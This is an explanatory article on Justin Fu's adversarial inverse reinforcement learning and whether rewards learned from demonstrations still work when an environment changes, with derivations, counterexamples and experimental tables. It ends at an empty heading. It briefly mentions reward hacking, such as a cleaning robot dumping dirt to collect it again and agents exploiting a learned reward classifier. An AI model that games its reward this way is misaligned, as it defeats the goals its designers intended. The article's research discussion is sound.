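# Justin Fu and adversarial inverse reinforcement learning: can a learned reward survive a change of environment?

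## Who is Justin Fu, and what problem with rewards did he take on?

Justin Fu is a machine-learning researcher who works on reinforcement learning, in which a program or robot (the agent) learns by trial and error to earn a high score. The reward function scores each step, and a person normally has to write it. Fu's best-known method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), instead infers the reward function from demonstrations of good behaviour. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) introduced it in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and claimed that, under stated conditions, the inferred reward still trains the right behaviour after the environment changes. Fu also led the work on *D4RL* (Fu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark for offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed dataset and makes no further trials.

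### Career and stated views

In his UC Berkeley doctoral thesis, *Offline Learning for Scalable Decision Making* (2021), Fu credits the teaching of the roboticist Pieter Abbeel with drawing him into artificial intelligence as an undergraduate. In Abbeel's laboratory he met Sergey Levine, who became his doctoral adviser. He also spent a year at Stanford and interned at Google Brain and DeepMind. CSAuthors, a bibliographic database, lists at least 25 papers under his name from 2016 to 2024. The most recent, *Improving Agent Behaviors with RL Fine-tuning for Autonomous Driving* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2024), lists Fu as last author and gives his affiliation as Waymo, the self-driving car company.

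Fu's thesis has no chapter on AIRL and does not cite the AIRL paper. By 2021 he was studying how to make good decisions from recorded data. In that setting the dataset already contains a reward for every step, so there is no need to work out where rewards come from.

His public views appear mostly as reasons for technical choices. In a blog post about the *D4RL* benchmark, Fu (2020) called it unreasonable to let a learning agent explore and make mistakes while it drives a car or treats hospital patients. He hoped that existing records from driving, medicine, education and dialogue could replace that trial and error. In his thesis, he favoured a "pessimistic" approach, in which an agent avoids situations that its data rarely covered. For instance, a controller that has learned only from slow local roads has little basis for driving on a freeway. He conceded that this approach can produce overly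 pessimistic algorithms, and suggested building models that can identify where they extrapolate accurately.

Safety in these passages means avoiding crashes, harm to patients and bad decisions on unfamiliar inputs. The AIRL paper comes closer to the question of whether an AI system has the goal people intended. In its introduction, Fu and colleagues wrote that some rewards, such as one for "socially acceptable" behaviour, are hard to specify, and that a naively specified reward can produce behaviour nobody intended. For the second point they cited *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and others. A year later, in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018) cited it again and added the textbook case of a vacuum-cleaner robot that is rewarded for picking up dirt and could dump it back on the floor to pick it up again. Both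 papers present the difficulty as a practical barrier to using reinforcement learning, and neither introduction argues from the dangers of more capable systems.

### Rewards, policies and values

*From Language to Goals* (Fu, Korattikara and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of a household robot that must reach a fruit bowl to show why a reward can be easier to specify than a behaviour. We can simplify the house to three rooms. The robot starts in the hall. The left door leads to the kitchen, where the bowl is, and the right door leads to the study, whose only exit leads back to the hall.

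The state is the room the robot is in, and an action is the choice of a door. The dynamics determine which room comes next, given the current room and the door. They are deterministic here because each door always leads to the same room, but they would be stochastic if a door stuck one time in ten. The robot chooses actions using a policy, written π(a|s), which gives the probability of action a in state s. The reward function assigns 1 point in the kitchen, where the errand ends, and 0 everywhere else. This reward is state-only because it depends on the room and not on the door.

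Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward. Points that arrive later count for less, by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

J(π) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ]

The value V(s) of a state is the total discounted reward that an agent can expect from that state onward if it acts as well as possible. With γ = 0.9, the kitchen has value 1, the hall 0.9 and the study 0.81. Q(s, a) is the total the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. The advantage of that action is A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s). In the hall, the left door has Q = 0.9 and advantage 0. The right door leads to a detour, so it has a lower Q of 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729 and an advantage of −0.171.

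### Copying behaviour and inferring its aim

If there is no reward function, only recordings of someone walking from the hall to the bowl, one option is to copy the demonstrator. Behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation, trains a policy to predict the demonstrator's action in each state. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon published in 2016, trains a classifier, called the discriminator, to tell the demonstrator's steps from the learner's, and trains the learner to fool it. Both methods produce a policy, which in this house is "take the left door".

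Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead infers the reward function that the demonstrator was pursuing. If a builder swaps the doors, so that the left one opens into the study, the copied policy sends the robot the wrong way. A reward of 1 for being in the kitchen remains correct, and the robot can learn a new route from it, though this requires another round of training. Fu and colleagues acknowledged in the language paper that a copied policy may be better where time or safety constraints rule out further learning in the new environment.

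Recordings alone do not settle what the demonstrator would do, since many policies fit the same demonstrations. Five walks through the left door are compatible with a person who always goes left and with one who goes left nine times in ten. The maximum-entropy model, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues brought to IRL in 2008, deals with this by assumption: the demonstrator picks better actions more often, but not always the best one. Entropy measures how spread out the choices are, and the model's demonstrator maximises reward plus entropy. Under deterministic dynamics, the probability of a whole route τ is then

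p(τ) ∝ exp( Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) )

A route that scores one point more than another is about 2.7 times as likely. Each candidate reward now gives each recorded route a probability, and IRL becomes a search for the reward that makes those routes most likely.

### Many rewards, one behaviour

A harder ambiguity remains, because many different rewards fit the same policy. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described the most important family of them in 1999. Take any function of state Φ, called a potential, and add a shaping term to the reward:

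r̂(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s′ is the next state. They proved that the best policy stays the same whatever Φ is. Along any route the terms cancel in pairs, because the +γΦ from entering a room offsets the −Φ, discounted by one more step, from leaving it. The only terms left are −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state, and a final term that vanishes if the route is long enough or ends at zero potential. Every route from the same start therefore gains or loses the same amount. They also proved that no other kind of added term can guarantee an unchanged best policy without knowledge of the dynamics.

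Engineers use shaping deliberately to give a learner hints along the way, but it causes a problem for IRL. The maximum-entropy probabilities depend only on the differences between routes' total rewards, and shaping does not change those differences. One therefore cannot tell from more demonstrations in the same house whether the inferred reward contains a shaping term.

The shaping matters once the house changes. If the potential is the value function, the shaped score in the original house is 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0 for the left door and 0 + 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.9 = −0.171 for the right door. Leaving the study and finishing in the kitchen both score 0. These scores are exactly the advantages, and training on them in the original house produces the correct behaviour. Suppose the learner has stored them as a score for each pair of room and door, and the builder then swaps the doors. The right door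 now leads to the bowl but still scores −0.171, while the left door and the walk back from the study still score 0. The highest available total is 0, and the robot earns it by shuttling between the hall and the study forever.

In the AIRL paper, Fu and colleagues made the general argument that new dynamics T′ break the cancellation when a reward attaches the shaping term to the action, as in r(s, a) + γΦ(T(s, a)) − Φ(s), where T(s, a) is the room the action used to lead to. A reward computed from the room the robot actually enters would keep the guarantee, because the 1999 theorem holds under any dynamics. But if an IRL method is free to score state-action pairs, nothing forces it to keep the reward and the shaping term separate. Fu set out to pick, among the rewards that explain a demonstration equally well, one that does not have the old environment built into it. AIRL approaches this by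 separating a state-only reward from a shaping term during learning.

### Goals from outcomes, language and traffic records

Demonstrations take effort to produce, and some of Fu's other work asks less of the person who sets the goal. In *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, or VICE, the user supplies examples of finished outcomes, such as pictures of a block in the right place, and doesn't need to know how to put it there. Fu and colleagues treated success as an event e and defined the reward as the logarithm of its probability, r(s, a) = log p(e = 1 | s, a). The user also states whether the event should occur at every step, at one particular step, or at least once. This choice affected how accurately a simulated arm threw a block at a target. The average distance from the target was 0.25 under "at least once" and 0.36 under "at every step".

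Fu and colleagues warned that an agent rewarded by a classifier trained on pictures of success and failure can learn to exploit the classifier, just as it can exploit a reward written by hand. VICE therefore retrains the classifier throughout, using the states the agent currently visits as negative examples, a method adapted from AIRL. The researchers compared VICE with a classifier trained once, with states from a random policy as the negative examples. In one task, a simulated four-legged robot had to crawl to a point 3 metres away. Under the "at least once" goal, it finished 0.62 metres from the point with VICE and 3.93 metres away with the fixed classifier, farther than where it started. With a true signal of success it finished 1.01 metres away, probably worse than with VICE because VICE's graded score gave more guidance before the robot first reached the point. These are averages of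 five runs with wide spreads, and in a simpler maze the true signal did better than VICE. The experiments measured distance to the goal in the environment where the agent had trained, so they give only indirect evidence about exploitation and did not test reward transfer, the use of a reward learned in one environment to train a policy in another.

*From Language to Goals*, which came out of an internship at Google, did test transfer. Fu and colleagues trained a neural network to turn a command and a view of the room into a reward. The commands followed two templates, "go to X" and "move X to Y", and the data covered 1,413 tasks in 76 simulated house layouts. A planner that knew the true reward and the map supplied ten demonstrations for each training task. The researchers measured how often an agent completed its task, both in the training houses and in houses the network had never seen.

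| What the agent used | Training houses | New houses |
|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy | 40.3% | 8.5% |
| GAIL discriminator as reward, exact planner | 66.9% | 28.3% |
| IRL reward, exact planner | 66.9% | 36.4% |
| IRL reward, trial-and-error learning | 8.0% | 8.0% |
| IRL reward, trial-and-error learning with shaping | 12.9% | 14.9% |
| Reward fitted to the true reward, exact planner | 86.1% | 65.7% |
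| Reward fitted to the true reward, trial-and-error learning with shaping | 54.7% | 57.5% |

The comparison with GAIL is the most informative, because the two methods tie in the training houses and differ only in the new ones. Cloning did badly even in the training houses, so its low score in new houses is not purely a failure of transfer. The lower rows are less encouraging for learned rewards. An exact planner needs a full map of the house. When the researchers replaced it with DQN, a standard trial-and-error algorithm, success in new houses fell from 36.4% to 8.0%, partly because an agent that moves at random almost never reaches the goal. Adding a shaping term computed from the true map raised success to 57.5% with the reward fitted to the truth, but only to 14.9% with the IRL reward. The researchers attributed this to noise in the inferred reward. Small false rewards do not mislead a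 planner that can take the large reward at the goal into account, but they do mislead a learner that has not yet found the goal. A reward whose best policy is still right in a new house can therefore be difficult to train on.

At Waymo, Fu worked on driving agents that first imitate human drivers and then improve through reinforcement learning. The title of a 2023 paper he co-wrote, *Imitation Is Not Enough*, states the motive. In the 2024 paper Peng and colleagues applied the approach to the simulated road users that surround a self-driving car in tests. Collisions are rare in records of human driving, so a model that only copies the records has few examples from which to learn to avoid them. They fine-tuned the model with a reward written by hand:

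r = −(distance from the position in the recorded human trajectory) − λ × (1 if the agent collides, otherwise 0)

The weight λ sets the size of the penalty for a collision. Fine-tuning reduced collisions and made the simulated traffic a better guide to which driving software performs well. The researchers described the result as aligning the agents with human preferences, but no step infers a reward from behaviour. They wrote the rule against collisions themselves, which is easy to do. It is hard to write a rule for driving as people do, and for this part the reward compares the agent's driving with what one driver did in one recorded scene, so it cannot score a scene that nobody has recorded.

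## How does AIRL learn a reward, and why should that reward transfer?

Suppose an agent stands at a start state with two exits. The left exit leads to a goal that pays 1 point per step for ever, and the right exit leads to a dead end that pays 0 for ever. With γ = 0.9, the goal is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 and the dead end is worth 0. Seen from the start, going left is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 and going right is worth 0. The advantage of left is therefore about 0 and the advantage of right is about −9. ("About", because a maximum-entropy demonstrator still takes the wrong exit once in roughly 8,100 attempts, which lowers both figures by 0.0001.)

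If the exits are swapped, an agent that receives the old advantages as its reward gets about 0 for going left, −9 for going right, and 0 for every step after that, wherever it ends up, so it goes left into the dead end. An agent that receives 1 point for each step at the goal learns to go right. The two rewards produced the same behaviour before the swap because they differ only by a shaping term.

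Researchers usually judged an IRL method by training an agent on the learned reward in the original environment, where both of these rewards would pass. On their project page, Fu, Luo and Levine compared this to "testing on your training set" and gave the example of a reward learned in a laboratory and then used in a home. They designed AIRL to recover a reward that still works when the environment changes.

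### From GAIL to a classifier that contains a reward

AIRL's training procedure comes from GAIL, a method designed to imitate without learning a reward. Many earlier IRL algorithms had to solve a full reinforcement learning problem each time they adjusted the reward. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) questioned whether this was necessary when the aim is only to imitate. GAIL alternates between training a discriminator to tell the demonstrator's steps from the policy's and training the policy to make them harder to tell apart. The discriminator is an unrestricted neural network that takes a state and an action. On the harder simulated robot tasks, GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of the demonstrator's performance. But if training fully succeeds, the policy's steps look the same as the demonstrator's, and the discriminator outputs 1/2 for all of them.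 A new agent can't learn from a constant reward, which is why Fu and colleagues considered GAIL's discriminator unsuitable as a reward.

Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, found a way to keep a reward inside the classifier. If the demonstrator produces an example with probability p and the learner produces it with probability q, the best possible classifier outputs p / (p + q). GAIL's network has to learn this whole expression. Yet the learner's policy is a known function, so one can calculate its share of q directly. Finn and colleagues put q into the formula and left the network to learn only the demonstrator's part. For a whole trajectory τ, the discriminator becomes

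D(τ) = exp(f(τ)) / ( exp(f(τ)) + q(τ) )

where f(τ) is a learned score. The best f no longer depends on the learner. It is the log-probability of the trajectory under the demonstrator, which in the maximum-entropy model with deterministic dynamics equals the trajectory's total reward plus a constant. Finn and colleagues proved that training this classifier amounts to a known sampling method for maximum-entropy IRL, called guided cost learning.

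Their paper was theoretical. Fu and colleagues implemented the method, which they named GAN-GCL, and found that it learned poorly. Its classifier gives each entire trajectory a single score, so the estimates vary widely from sample to sample and the classifier easily overfits. AIRL applies the same construction to single steps.

### The training loop

AIRL starts with a set of demonstrations, an untrained policy π and an untrained discriminator. It then repeats four steps:

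1. Run π in the environment and record its trajectories.
2. Train the discriminator to separate the demonstrator's steps from the learner's, using the form D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / ( exp(f(s, a)) + π(a|s) ). Only f changes in this step.
3. Give each of the learner's steps the reward log D − log(1 − D).
4. Improve π on that reward with any reinforcement learning algorithm.

The reward in the third step simplifies. Dividing D by 1 − D leaves exp(f) / π, so

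log D(s, a) − log(1 − D(s, a)) = f(s, a) − log π(a|s)

The term −log π(a|s) is large for actions the policy rarely takes, and its average over the policy's own actions is the policy's entropy. The learner therefore maximises the score f plus entropy, just as the maximum-entropy model assumes the demonstrator maximises reward plus entropy.

In the two-exit example, suppose that f already equals 0 for left and −9 for right, and that the untrained policy picks each exit half the time. D is then 0.67 for left and 0.0002 for right, and the rewards are 0.69 and −8.31, so the policy shifts towards the left exit. As it shifts, −log π shrinks for left and grows for right. Once the policy goes right only once in about 8,100 attempts, both rewards are close to 0 and D is 1/2 for either exit. The policy now matches the demonstrator, and further training doesn't change it.

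Fu and colleagues observed that a reward trained only against the current policy can lose the signal it gave to earlier policies, which makes the final reward hard to use for training a new agent from scratch. To reduce this problem, they also trained the discriminator on samples from the previous 20 rounds.

AIRL's move from trajectories to single steps needs justification. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, starts from the log-odds that a whole trajectory came from the demonstrator. The environment's probabilities cancel, which leaves a sum of f − log π over the steps, plus a constant. AIRL keeps the term for one step. Kang points out that an exact classifier of single steps would compute something different, because it would have to consider every time and history that could have led to the step. Kang defends the shortcut by arguing that it gives the policy the right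 objective and gives the discriminator a gradient of the same form as in maximum-entropy IRL.

Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the two gradients are equal if there is no discounting, the dynamics are deterministic, and f is already the advantage function of some reward for which π is the best policy. Nothing guarantees the last condition during training. The derivation therefore shows what AIRL has learned if it reaches its optimum, but gives only a partial reason to expect that it will.

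### What the score becomes at the optimum

At the optimum the learner behaves exactly like the demonstrator, so the discriminator outputs 1/2 for every step. GAIL ends in the same place, but AIRL's formula still contains f. For D to equal 1/2, exp(f(s, a)) must equal π(a|s), which is by now the demonstrator's own policy π_E(a|s). In the maximum-entropy model that policy has a known form:

π_E(a|s) = exp( Q(s, a) − V(s) ), with V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s, a)

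This V is a smoothed version of the maximum over actions, which is where the small corrections in the two-exit example come from. Taking logarithms gives

f(s, a) = log π_E(a|s) = Q(s, a) − V(s) = A(s, a)

So the discriminator's score converges to the demonstrator's advantage, which is the same reward that sent the agent into the dead end. Fu and colleagues called this reward "heavily entangled" because its value for each action depends on what the best policy would do in the training environment. This version of AIRL imitates efficiently, but the reward it learns is poorly suited to other environments.

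Kang adds that the advantage contains no information beyond the demonstrator's choice probabilities, which economists were using in the 1990s to study decisions over time. The advantage does not separate an action's immediate reward from its later consequences. Economists often separate the two by fixing the reward of one action in every state beforehand. In a well-known study of when to replace bus engines, for example, the cost of a new engine is fixed in the model, not estimated. Fu and colleagues wanted to avoid such an assumption and restricted the form of the reward instead.

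### Separating the reward from the shaping

They built the score from two learned functions:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

Here g is the learned reward, and h is a potential function that accounts for the shaping. Training the discriminator fits both together. The user then discards h and trains an agent in a new environment on g alone.

If the score were g alone, the discriminator could never reach its optimum, because both exits leave from the same state and g(start) cannot be 0 for one and −9 for the other. The exits lead to different states, so including h(s′) allows the score to differ between them.

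The two-exit example shows how the split comes out. Once at the goal or in the dead end, the agent has nothing to choose, so the advantage there is 0. At the optimum f must equal the advantage at every step:

- staying at the goal: g(goal) + 0.9h(goal) − h(goal) = 0
- staying in the dead end: g(end) + 0.9h(end) − h(end) = 0
- going left: g(start) + 0.9h(goal) − h(start) ≈ 0
- going right: g(start) + 0.9h(end) − h(start) ≈ −9

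Subtracting the fourth equation from the third gives h(goal) − h(end) = 10. The first two equations make g one tenth of h in both places, so g(goal) − g(end) = 1. Training has therefore turned a 9-point preference between the two exits into a 1-point difference between the two places. That difference matches the true reward, so an agent trained on g after the swap will go right.

The same reasoning works more generally. With deterministic dynamics and a reward that depends only on the state, the advantage is

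A(s, a) = r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s)

which has the same form as f. Setting g = r and h = V is therefore one solution. Fu and colleagues proved that under their conditions every solution agrees with it up to constants:

g(s) = r(s) + constant, h(s) = V(s) + constant

Kang derives that if h = V + c, then g = r + (1 − γ)c. With c = 5, the example's learned reward would be 1.5 at the goal and 0.5 in the dead end. Adding the same amount to every step changes no decision as long as all routes last equally long. The demonstrations do determine the reward's scale, because a maximum-entropy demonstrator would take the wrong exit far less often if the reward at the goal were 2 per step.

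The result assumes that the true reward and g both depend only on the state. If g could also depend on the action, setting g(s, a) = log π_E(a|s) − γh(s′) + h(s) would fit the demonstrations perfectly for any h. The result also assumes that training has reached the exact optimum, and that the dynamics are deterministic and meet the decomposability condition. In a stochastic environment, where the next state is one draw out of several, Fu and colleagues described f as a single-sample estimate of the advantage.

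### Which environments are decomposable?

Two states are linked if some state, possibly one of the two, can lead to either of them in a single step. If x is linked to y and y to z, then x is also linked to z. The dynamics are decomposable if every state is linked to every other.

The condition ensures that the score determines g and h up to added constants. Suppose that two different pairs of g and h produce the same score for every possible step. A difference in the next state's term must then cancel any difference between the pairs in the current state's terms. The current state's terms are the same whichever action the agent takes, so the cancelling difference must be the same for every state the agent can reach in one step from there. It is therefore the same for all linked states, and if all states are linked, it is constant everywhere.

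Gleave and Toyer give a simple environment that fails the test. An agent moves one square at a time on a checkerboard, up, down, left or right. Each move takes it to a square of the other color, so squares are linked only to squares of the same color.

With γ = 0.9, the learned reward could include a false reward of 1 on every white square and −0.9 on every black one. Because the colours alternate along any endless route, the discounted false rewards add up to 1 from a white starting square and 0 from a black one. They therefore don't affect behaviour, and no demonstration can be used to detect them. Now suppose the agent can stand still in a new environment, where the true goal is a black square that gives a reward of 1 per step. Under the learned reward, waiting at the goal gives 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 per step, while waiting on any white square gives 1. The agent stops on a white square and ignores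 the goal, even though the learned reward depends only on the state. If the training environment had allowed standing still, all the squares would have been linked and the false reward would have been impossible.

The two-exit example also does not fully meet the condition. Nothing leads back to the start, so the start's reward remains undetermined. This made no difference above, because the agent receives that reward once whatever it does, but it could matter in an environment where the agent can return. Letting the demonstrator also wait at the start would link the start, the goal and the dead end. Fu and colleagues likewise suggested adding a "stay" action at every state in environments where the agent can keep revisiting states. They stated that all the environments in their experiments met the condition. Gleave and Toyer could not determine whether standard simulated-robot tasks and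 Atari games meet it.

### Disentangled rewards

Fu and colleagues gave a name to the property they wanted. A learned reward r′(s, a, s′) is *disentangled* with respect to a true reward r(s, a, s′) and a set of dynamics if, under every dynamics T in the set, the two rewards have the same optimal policy:

π*(a|s) under r′ and T = π*(a|s) under r and T

Whether a reward is disentangled depends on the chosen set of environments. In the two-exit example, the advantage is disentangled if the set contains only the original layout, but not if it also includes the swapped one. The definition also requires the two policies to match exactly, and Fu and colleagues left rewards that give nearly the right policy for later work. Because these are maximum-entropy policies, they must agree on the probability of every action, which is stricter than agreeing on the best one.

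Theorem 5.1 of the AIRL paper gives a sufficient condition for a reward to transfer. Suppose the true reward depends only on the state and the training dynamics are decomposable. If an IRL method finds a state-only reward that produces the optimal policy in the training environment, then that reward is disentangled with respect to *all* dynamics, meaning that it still produces the optimal policy when the dynamics change.

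The proof begins with the fact that two rewards with the same maximum-entropy policy have Q-functions that differ only by some function of the state, b(s). Writing out each Q-function as reward plus discounted future value then gives, for deterministic dynamics,

r′(s) = r(s) + γb(s′) − b(s)

So the learned reward is the true one plus a shaping term. Neither r′(s) nor r(s) depends on the action, so b(s′) cannot either, and all states reachable from s in one step must have the same b. Decomposability then implies that b is the same in every state. This makes the shaping term a constant, which has no effect on the best policy under any dynamics. Fu and colleagues stated the theorem for stochastic dynamics too, where the equation involves only the average of b over possible next states. Gleave and Toyer proved their version only for deterministic dynamics.

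Conversely, by Theorem 5.2, a reward that is disentangled for all dynamics must be a function of the state alone. Fu and colleagues argued for this with an example of a reward that depends on the action. From state S, action a leads to state A and action b leads to state B, and the agent returns to S from either. The true reward is 1 for returning from A and −1 for returning from B, so the best policy always chooses a. The best policy stays the same if each reward is given one step earlier, with 1 for action a, −1 for action b and 0 for the return trips. But if the dynamics change so that a leads to B and b leads to A, an agent optimizing this shifted reward still chooses a. It then visits B on every lap and receives −1 each time under the true reward.

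The example rules out attaching the payment to the action, but not every reward that depends on more than the current state. Gleave and Toyer proved that adding a shaping term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where s′ is the state the agent actually enters, leaves the maximum-entropy policy unchanged under all dynamics. Adding such a term to the true reward gives a reward that is disentangled by Fu's definition but depends on s′ as well as s, so Theorem 5.2 is too broad as worded.

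## Do AIRL's rewards transfer as claimed?

Fu and colleagues tested AIRL on three kinds of problem. For each, they trained an agent on a known reward, then gave AIRL demonstrations of the agent's behaviour but not the reward. They then changed the environment, trained a new agent there on the reward AIRL had learned, and scored that agent with the true reward.

### The transfer experiments

The smallest problems had 16 states, 4 actions and randomly drawn probabilities of moving between states. The agent earned 1 point for each action it took from state 0 and nothing elsewhere. When the learned reward could depend only on the state, AIRL recovered the true reward up to a constant, and an agent trained on it did as well as possible after the researchers drew new probabilities. When the learned reward could also depend on the action, AIRL recovered a shaped advantage instead, and an agent trained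 on it under the new probabilities did only slightly better than random actions.

In the maze experiment, a moving point had to reach a goal behind a wall. The way round the wall was on the left during training and on the right during the test. The "ant" experiment changed the agent's body. AIRL learned a reward from a simulated four-legged robot running forwards, and the researchers then shrank and disabled its two front legs. The intact robot ran with its body sideways to its direction of travel. The damaged one could not do this, so it had to turn to face the way it was going and crawl on its hind legs.

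Qureshi, Yip and Boots (2018), in *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built close copies of the maze and ant tasks to compare AIRL with their successor to it, EAIRL. The table gives mean scores over five runs, and higher is better. The two studies use different scales, so each score should be compared with the first row of its column.

| What the agent used | Maze, Fu and colleagues | Ant, Fu and colleagues | Maze, Qureshi and colleagues | Ant, Qureshi and colleagues |
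|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | −8.45 | 315.5 | −4.98 | 432.7 |
| AIRL, state-only reward | −8.82 | 130.3 | −8.07 | 175.5 |
| AIRL, reward may depend on action | −31.2 | −41.4 | −19.28 | 46.1 |
| EAIRL, reward may depend on action | – | – | −7.01 | 348.4 |
| GAN-GCL, state-only reward | −41.8 | −43.4 | – | – |
| Policy copied by GAIL, no retraining | −29.9 | −58.8 | – | – |

The comparison between the two forms of AIRL is the fairest, because both agents trained afresh in the new environment. The GAIL policy was copied over without retraining, and GAN-GCL learned badly even in the original environments. AIRL with a state-only reward did clearly better than the other form of AIRL in both tasks and both studies.

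AIRL's learned reward worked almost as well as the true reward in the original maze, but the damaged ant reached only 41% of the score achieved with the true reward, as did Qureshi and colleagues' ant. Fu and colleagues described the behaviour in their transfer tests as "optimal or near-optimal", which fits the maze and the small random problems but not the ant. They also did not report the spread of these scores, and one moved wall and one damaged body are a narrow sample of the ways an environment can change.

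The state-only restriction can also lower scores when the environment stays the same. Fu and colleagues tested plain imitation separately, with 50 demonstrations per task. On Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot, AIRL scored 1839.8 when its reward could depend on the action and 891.9 when it could depend only on the state. The demonstrator scored 1811.2 and a random agent −988.4. The gap between the two forms of AIRL was smaller on the intact ant (1089.3 for state-only against 1238.6) and nearly vanished on a swimming robot. With 20 demonstrations, Qureshi and colleagues found a much larger loss from the restriction, with scores of 121 against 1826 on Half-Cheetah and 271 against 646 on the ant.

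Fu and his colleagues traced the loss in performance to the true rewards in these tasks, which penalise large forces at the joints. That penalty depends on the action, so a state-only reward cannot express it. In their transfer test, the ant trained on AIRL's state-only reward moved aggressively and sometimes flipped over. The theory does not cover the ant's success, because it assumes that the true reward depends only on the state.

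### Four conditions

According to Kang, AIRL's guarantee depends on four conditions: a state-only reward, deterministic dynamics, states that are linked and covered, and training that reaches the exact optimum. He argues that each is necessary.

If the reward may depend on the action, the full shaping ambiguity returns. If the dynamics are random, AIRL's score contains the potential of the actual next state, while the advantage contains the average potential over all possible next states, so in general no choice of g and h makes the two equal at every step.

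Coverage concerns which states the observed steps enter and leave. The function h is undetermined at any state that no step enters, and g is undetermined at any state that no step leaves. If the states fall into separate linked groups, each group can have its own constant, so the learned reward may favour one group over another for no reason. Kang notes that deterministic systems with little branching routinely have this problem.

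If training stops before the optimum, the learned score depends on the current policy and discriminator. It is not the exact advantage, so it cannot be split exactly into reward and shaping. The same happens if the discriminator cannot express the best classifier. In the continuous tasks, Fu and colleagues used a linear function for g, so AIRL could recover the true reward exactly only if that reward was linear in the inputs. Neural network training usually comes close to the optimum without reaching it, and their theorem does not bound the loss after transfer in that case.

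Gleave and Toyer's checkerboard grid also shows that the false reward can be arbitrarily large when states are unlinked. With γ = 0.9, a potential of 0 on white squares and 10 on black ones adds 9 to the reward on every white square and subtracts 10 from it on every black one, without changing behaviour.

Once the agent can stand still, staying on a white square is worth 9 / (1 − 0.9) = 90, while a goal with a true reward of 1 per step is worth 10. The agent may then fail to go to the goal even if the goal is on a white square. Staying at that goal yields 10 per step, or 100 in total, but for an agent that starts on a white square two moves away, the trip is worth 9 − 9 + 0.81 × 100 = 81, less than the 90 for staying put. Potentials of 0 and 1,000 would fit the same demonstrations equally well, so no number of demonstrations limits the size of the false reward.

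The problem with the grid is that returning to any square takes an even number of moves. Rawat and Rust (2026) cite a relevant 2021 proof by Kim and colleagues in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of economic and machine-learning work on inferring rewards. Kim and colleagues proved that, in problems with finitely many states, behaviour can determine the reward in their strong sense only if the graph of possible moves is aperiodic, which rules out this grid.

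### What random dynamics do to the theorem

The proof of Theorem 5.1 has a gap when the dynamics are random. In that case Fu and colleagues showed only that the learned reward r′ and the true reward r satisfy

r′(s) = r(s) + γE[b(s′)] − b(s)

for every action, where the average runs over the next states that the action can produce. E[b(s′)] must therefore be the same for every action, and they concluded that every possible next state has the same potential b. With random dynamics, however, the averages can agree while the potentials differ.

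A problem with three states, A, B and C, shows this. From any state, the first action leads to A or B with equal probability, and the second always leads to C. Every state can lead to all three, so the dynamics are decomposable. Suppose the true reward is 1 in C and 0 elsewhere, and b is 0 in A, 10 in B and 5 in C. Then b averages 5 over the next states for both actions, and the formula gives a learned reward of 4.5 in A, −5.5 in B and 0.5 in C.

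In training, the learned reward on the next step averages −0.5 after the first action and 0.5 after the second. The difference is 1, as it is under the true reward, so the best policy is unchanged. If the environment changes so that the first action always leads to A, an agent trained on the learned reward will choose that action every time, for 4.5 points a step, and almost never visit C, the only state where the true reward is positive. This example satisfies every assumption of the theorem, so the theorem is false for random dynamics unless one adds a further condition.

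Kang supplies the condition, which he calls completeness. It requires that any potential whose average is the same for every action be constant. He draws on a 2021 paper in which Cao and colleagues worked out which rewards can be identified from behaviour in the maximum-entropy model. In his restatement, behaviour determines a state-only reward up to a constant exactly when only constant potentials produce a shaping term that depends on the state alone.

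This also explains why AIRL could succeed on the 16-state problems, whose dynamics were random. With four actions in each state, a hidden potential must have the same average under all four, which gives three equations per state, or 48 equations for only 16 unknown values. A constant potential always satisfies them, but when the transition probabilities are drawn at random, almost certainly no other potential does. In the three-state problem, every state gives the same single equation, which a non-constant potential can easily satisfy.

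The count shows only whether the data could identify the reward. AIRL's score still used the sampled next state, so it could not match the advantage exactly. The successful recovery suggests that this error was small in these problems. In problems with less varied dynamics, the data could fail to identify the reward, or the error could be too large to recover it.

In 2024, Zhan, Wu and colleagues proposed a variant that deals with the mismatch by learning a model of the dynamics and replacing the potential of the actual next state with the average the model predicts. Kang points out that this lets the score equal the advantage, apart from errors in the model, but does not help with completeness. In the three-state example, such a method could fit the demonstrations perfectly and still return 4.5, −5.5 and 0.5.

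Random dynamics also complicate other forms of IRL. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compared two standard ways to fit a reward. One maximises the probability of the demonstrated actions. The other, which underlies both maximum-entropy IRL and GAIL, finds the reward under which the demonstrations fall least short of the best achievable total. They proved that the two methods agree given unlimited data, but for a finite set of demonstrations they proved agreement only under deterministic dynamics. Under random dynamics, the two objectives differ by a sum of terms V(s′) − E[V(s′)], each the difference between the value of the state reached and its expected value. These differences average to zero in the long run but not in a given sample.

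They also proved that, for rewards that are linear in known features, the squared error of the second method shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. Their measure of error excludes changes in the reward that don't affect behaviour. More data therefore improves the estimate of the part of the reward that can be inferred from behaviour, but doesn't further constrain the potentials in the grid and the three-state problem.

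### Rewards that depend on the action

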